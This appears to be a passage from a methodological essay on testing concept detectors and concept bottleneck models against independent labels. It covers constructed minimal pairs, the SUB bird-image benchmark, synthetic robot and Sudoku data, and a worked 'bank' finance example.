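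To compare the two lists, the evaluator can use a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in their 1959 paper *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They measured several traits by several methods and calculated all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and more strongly than measures of different traits, even those measured by the same method (discriminant validity).

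Suppose the old list puts lotteries under finance and only casinos under gambling, while the new list puts both under gambling. Of 1,000 passages, 160 are about banks and markets, 40 about lotteries, 40 about casinos, and the rest about other subjects. Detectors that follow the old list perfectly have these correlations with perfect labels from the new list:

| | New list: finance | New list: gambling |
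|---|---|---|
| Old list: finance | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Old list: gambling | −0.09 | 0.69 |

The old finance concept includes something that is labelled gambling in the new list, even though the correlation of 0.87 seems to confirm the finance detector. The 0.22 correlation with gambling shows this, because the new list's own finance and gambling labels have a correlation of −0.13. Reading the passages where the lists differ would reveal that the extra material is about lotteries. The comparison cannot settle which definition is better, because that depends on what users of the detector take "finance" to mean.

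One concept on one list may also correspond to several on the other. Klotz and colleagues allowed for this when they matched SAE features to existing human attribute lists. They picked the feature that best matched an attribute, set aside the images it accounted for, and looked for another feature to cover the rest. They stopped when adding a feature no longer improved the match. The same feature can match several attributes, which may mean it merges them.

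The method counts a match when any one feature is active, so it works for a broad concept that has split into kinds, such as finance into banking and insurance. It does not work for a concept like "striped belly" that has split into a feature for stripes and one for bellies, because a striped wing would count as a match. Evaluators comparing two lists should therefore test "and" combinations as well as "or" combinations before concluding that a concept is missing.

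### When the pipeline defines the concept

One objection to independent relabelling is that some concepts have no meaning outside the pipeline. If a company writes a content policy and builds a detector for violations, the policy determines what a violation is, so an outside expert who would define violations differently has not found an error.

The objection holds for the concept list when the claim concerns the policy itself. Wei and colleagues discuss such a case under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. The Act covers content that breaks a platform's own terms as well as illegal content. When the question is whether content breaks those terms, the platform's published rules are the right standard, and a second concept list would test something else.

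But the objection does not justify using the original annotator. A policy that bans threats of violence does not ban the sentence "this bug is killing me", even if the labelling model flags it every time. People who had no part in the labelling can apply the written policy to new texts, and the policy's writers can decide the cases it leaves unclear. The writers should not see the detector's output before deciding, because they might adjust the policy to fit it.

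The standard for illegal content is the law, so a platform that substitutes its own policy has to show that the policy matches the law. The same applies to a company that claims to detect "hate speech" or "finance" in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify the reference labels for measuring accuracy, which lets platforms choose the labels that make them look best.

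The original annotator's labels are the right reference in one case, when a team trains a small model only to reproduce a large model's decisions at lower cost. The team then needs to measure agreement with the large model, so it can report 99% agreement without relabelling, as long as it does not call the figure accuracy.

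## Testing on constructed cases and new data sources

An evaluator can build test inputs whose correct answers are known in advance instead of paying for better labels. The simplest kind is a *minimal pair*, two inputs that differ only in whether the concept is present. A detector that responds to the concept should classify the two inputs differently, while one that has learned an accompanying cue will usually classify them the same way, regardless of who labelled its training data.

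*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that are only correlated with it, so ordinary accuracy can hide this reliance.

### The SUB images

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for models trained on CUB, the bird dataset. Each of its 38,400 generated images shows one of 33 CUB species with a single attribute replaced, such as a cardinal with a spotted breast. The set covers 768 combinations of species and new attribute, with 50 images of each. A model that infers concepts from the species would predict the cardinal's usual breast pattern.

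Image generators also tend to draw a species as it normally looks. When the researchers asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, they got an ordinary blue jay. They therefore had the generator, FLUX.1-dev, draw two images at once from the same random noise. For the spotted cardinal, they paired a cardinal with a brown thrasher, which naturally has a spotted breast. FLUX turns noise into a picture in many small steps, predicting at each step which noise to remove. The researchers averaged the two predictions where they were similar and left the rest unchanged. The averaged portion shrank from the whole prediction at the first steps to none of it by the end, so the pictures start out alike and then diverge. The researchers kept only the picture of the cardinal.

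Bader and colleagues then filtered heavily:

1. They used only the 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 trial images.
2. They chose 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a language model that accepts images, identified with at least 90% accuracy in CUB photographs.
3. They generated 500 images for each combination, discarded those in which InternVL saw the wrong attribute, and kept the 50 about which it was most confident. If fewer than 50 passed, they dropped the combination, which left 831.
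4. Four volunteers judged 40 images per attribute. The researchers dropped unreliable attributes and combinations, which left 32 attributes and the final 768 combinations.

The volunteers judged 98.9% of the remaining attributes correct. This figure is slightly optimistic because the researchers had used the same judgements to drop the weak attributes. In a second round, volunteers choosing from all the options for an attribute, such as every breast pattern, picked the intended one 94.0% of the time.

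### How models scored on SUB

SUB has two scores. S⁺ is the share of images on which the model reports the new attribute, and S⁻ is the share on which it does not report the old one. A model that always answers "absent" gets 0% on S⁺ and 100% on S⁻. A model that recognises the species and looks up that species' concepts gets 0% on both.

The table combines results from Bader and colleagues (2025) with results for newer models from Alshami and colleagues (2026). AR-CBM predicts concepts one at a time, each based partly on its earlier predictions. SCBM models how concepts vary together, and MCBM is designed to keep unrelated information out of each concept. The tests cover the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts.

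| Model | Year of test | S⁺ | S⁻ | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, concepts and species learned separately | 2025 | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, concepts and species learned together | 2025 | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| CBM with a separate network for each concept | 2025 | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM | 2025 | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| CBM | 2026 | 28.3% | 61.2% | 95% |
| CEM | 2026 | 32.6% | 52.3% | 96% |
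| AR-CBM | 2026 | 33.9% | 50.2% | 96% |
| SCBM (two versions) | 2026 | 30.7%, 33.9% | 51.1%, 52.1% | 96% |
| MCBM | 2026 | 32.9% | 58.9% | 72% |
| People | 2025 | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

Both papers describe an S⁺ below 50% as worse than chance, which is too harsh because most concepts are absent from most birds and a sensible model rarely answers "present". Adding the two scores gives a fairer comparison, since a model that ignored the image and reported every attribute equally often would total 100%. For all the models tested in 2026, the sum is between 82% and 92%, so they reported the old attribute more often than the new one. The 2025 CEM is the clear exception, with a sum of 133%. The 2026 CEM had much higher concept accuracy against the CUB labels but did worse on SUB, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

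AR-CBM and SCBM did no better than a basic CBM. Both use correlations between concepts, which SUB is designed to break. MCBM's S⁺ is hard to interpret because its standard deviation across training runs was 18 points.

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar vision-language models, which had to choose the best option for an attribute or "none". The models chose the new attribute on 39% to 47% of images, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. They chose the old attribute on 18% to 27% of images, two to three times as often as guessing would. These models respond to what is in the picture but are biased towards the species' usual appearance.

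The filtering is unlikely to explain the low scores, because InternVL kept the images in which it could most easily detect the attribute. A bigger weakness is that SUB contains no unedited images for comparison. In *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026), a model called APN-lite was tested on SUB images with a new eye colour and rated the new colour above the usual one 77.5% of the time. But it did the same on 65.8% of real photographs of those species, which mostly show the usual colour, so most of its apparent success was not due to the edit. The synCUB and synCOCO images of Klotz and colleagues avoid this problem because each edited image is paired with its original.

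### Synthetic data for training and testing

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate the training data too, so they know every correct label and can change one property of the data at a time. One generator draws robots from nine body parts, such as a round or square head, and assigns each robot to one of two invented types by a known rule. The other makes Sudoku boards. Its 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid if all 27 are true. Users can choose the concept list and who labels it, add wrong or missing labels, and make the images harder to read.

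In the main robot experiment, a robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten shapes, but the training robots have only six. A complete concept list includes "pointy feet". An incomplete list has a separate concept for each of the six shapes, as annotators might write if they had seen only the training robots. The table shows how often a CBM predicted the robot's type correctly, before and after the researchers replaced its concept predictions with the true values wherever this seemed likely to change the answer.

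| Concept list | Training labels | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Correct | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete | Correct | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete | From CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

The CBM beat an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%, only when it had the complete list. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to the data. When every concept was corrected, the CBM with the incomplete list was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of those with new ones. With the complete list, it was right on 93% and 91%. All six foot concepts are false for a robot with new feet, so correcting them cannot show whether its feet are pointy.

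Three other designs can pass on information beyond the listed concepts, but with the incomplete list, none of them beat the ordinary network either. Because the researchers knew which concept was missing, they could find a separate fault in each model. A probe trained on robots with new feet recovered the foot shape from the CEM's internal representation with 99% accuracy, but the CEM's final classifier made little use of that information. For concepts it could not recognise, ProbCBM had learned nearly identical codes for "present" and "absent", so correcting those concepts changed little. ECBM was 8 points more accurate without any training on the concepts.

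The fall from 71.9% to 53.6% with CLIP's labels has two possible causes. The final classifier may have learned CLIP's version of each concept, so correcting the concepts to their true values causes errors. Or it may rely on leakage, the extra information in the concept scores, which a correction erases. To test this, the researchers "corrected" the model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. On the robots affected, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the true values. Leakage therefore seems to explain most of the loss. But the table does not isolate the effect of CLIP's labels, because that row uses a label-free CBM, a different design from the other two.

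Another experiment shows that two annotators with the same error rate can differ in how much their answers help. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's errors were spread evenly, but the language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Over the complete and incomplete lists together, the expert's answers produced 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's produced 11%. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, the results swapped too.

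The experiments with wrong labels are less relevant to circular scoring because the errors were random. In the Sudoku task, flipping 30% of the training labels for board validity lowered a CBM's score by about 5 points and the ordinary network's by about 20. A team studying shared errors could instead introduce the same consistent error into the training labels and one copy of the test labels, then compare scores on that copy with scores on the true labels.

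Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their data simplifies real tasks, so the absolute accuracies may be too optimistic. They expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. In a single run on 25 CUB species, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% for a CBM with human labels and lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% for a label-free CBM. The results were similar in the robot task.

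### Writing a test for text

For text, the evaluator first needs a written definition of the concept and a list of suspected cues, which may be single words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that reasoning transcripts often contain "wait", so an SAE feature that responds only to this word can look like a reasoning detector. In the finance example, the suspected cue is "bank".

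The evaluator then writes sentences in sets of four, so that the cue and the concept vary separately:

| | About finance | Not about finance |
|---|---|---|
| With "bank" | We walked to the bank to deposit the cheque. | We walked to the bank to feed the ducks. |
| Without "bank" | We walked to the counter to deposit the cheque. | We walked to the pond to feed the ducks. |

Changing the errand should change the detector's answer, and changing the place should not. Suppose that over 200 such sets, the detector marks these shares of sentences as finance:

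| | About finance | Not about finance |
|---|---|---|
| With "bank" | 98% | 90% |
| Without "bank" | 70% | 2% |

The concept effect is the average difference between the columns, ½(8 + 68) = 38 points. The cue effect is the average difference between the rows, ½(28 + 88) = 58 points. A perfect detector would have a concept effect of 100 points and a cue effect of 0, so this one depends more on the cue word than on the concept.

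If every set mentioned cheques and ducks, those words would become new cues. The sentences therefore need to vary, and those used to adjust the detector should not share wording with the final test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this on a large scale for grammar. It combines ten sentence templates, 40 subjects and 20 distracting nouns, with each noun in singular and plural, to make 32,000 prompts. Only the subject's number determines the correct verb form. The test prompts use separate templates and words.

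Some cases should be harder than the sets of four. "The hospital asked the blood bank for two more units" and "Linguists study how loan words enter a language" contain financial words but are not about finance. "Dana still owes her brother for the car" is about a debt but has no obvious financial vocabulary. Whether a private debt counts as finance depends on the written definition.

Finally, the evaluator adds natural passages from a source that was not in the training data, such as parish newsletters, including some that contain "bank". Occasionally a simple rule can label natural text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests whether models detect two-word phrases such as "social security". Each test has 1,600 examples with the phrase and 1,600 with only one of the two words. No such rule exists for finance, so people who have not seen the pipeline's labels have to label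 the newsletters.

### How constructed tests can fail

The label on a constructed sentence shows only what the writer intended. If a language model writes the finance sentences and includes some about lotteries, the test will count lotteries as finance. People who had no part in the writing should label the finished sentences without seeing the intended labels.

Using a model to filter the sentences can reintroduce the original annotator's errors. Suppose the finance team uses its labelling model to remove badly written examples. The model misclassifies "We walked to the bank to feed the ducks" as being about finance and rejects the sentence as mislabelled, so the test loses the cases that would expose the error. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) instead had four people check 1,600 generated animal pictures and kept only the 1,103 that all four accepted, even after regenerating some of the others.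 The annotators saw the intended attributes as they judged, which may have made them more lenient.

Edits can also change more than the concept. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some editing methods change a face's hair colour, gender and makeup at once. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for this by marking the region that should change, then requiring enough change inside it and little outside. This check doesn't establish whether the change inside the region is the right one, so people still need to look at the edited images. A control edit, such as replacing "walked" with "cycled", shows how much a detector's output varies when the concept stays the same.

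Constructed inputs may also be unlike real ones. In SUB, volunteers recognised the intended species more than 90% of the time for only 10 of the 33 species. The new attribute may still be visible in images of the other 23, but an image that is hard to recognise as a cardinal, for example, is a weaker test of whether the model infers concepts from the species. The mix of examples is artificial too. Half of the "bank" sentences in the finance test are not about finance, so the detector's accuracy on them does not estimate its accuracy on news.

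### Separating a harder test from copied errors

A lower score on new data does not prove that the original score was circular, because the new texts may use unfamiliar vocabulary or the concept may be harder to recognise in them. To separate these explanations, the evaluator has the old annotator label the new texts as well and scores the detector against both sets of labels.

Suppose the finance detector's accuracy falls from 96% to 85% on both a travel site and a chat forum:

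| Test texts | Agreement with the old annotator | Agreement with independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 99% | 96% |
| Travel site | 97% | 85% |
| Chat forum | 86% | 85% |

If the independent labels are right, the old annotator is wrong on 12% of the travel passages, which mention river banks, and the detector repeats all of these errors. On the forum, the old annotator is wrong on only 1% of messages, and the detector makes most of its mistakes on messages the annotator labeled correctly, perhaps because it has trouble with slang. Scoring the detector against the independent labels alone would have shown the same drop in both places.

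The detector can share the annotation pipeline's errors without having copied them, because both may fail on the same hard texts. A stronger test is to correct the training labels, retrain the same kind of detector on the same texts, and run it on the new source again. People could start by correcting the labels on training passages that contain "bank". If the original detector learned its river bank errors from the labels, the retrained detector's accuracy should rise to about 97% on the travel site and barely change on the forum.

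Bader and colleagues made a similar comparison by training CBMs on the original CUB annotations instead of the voted labels. With this change, the CBM that learns concepts and species separately reported the old attribute on 26.4% of SUB images, down from 48.4%. This suggests that the model had learned from the voted labels to report what is usual for a species, although some of the fall may only reflect a greater tendency to answer "absent". The model also found the new attribute less often, on 32.8% of images instead of 40.8%, so the voted labels cannot be the only problem. Other possible causes are random errors in the original annotations, the unusual combinations of attributes, and the generated pictures themselves. Testing the same models on generated pictures of ordinary birds would show how much of the difficulty comes from the pictures.
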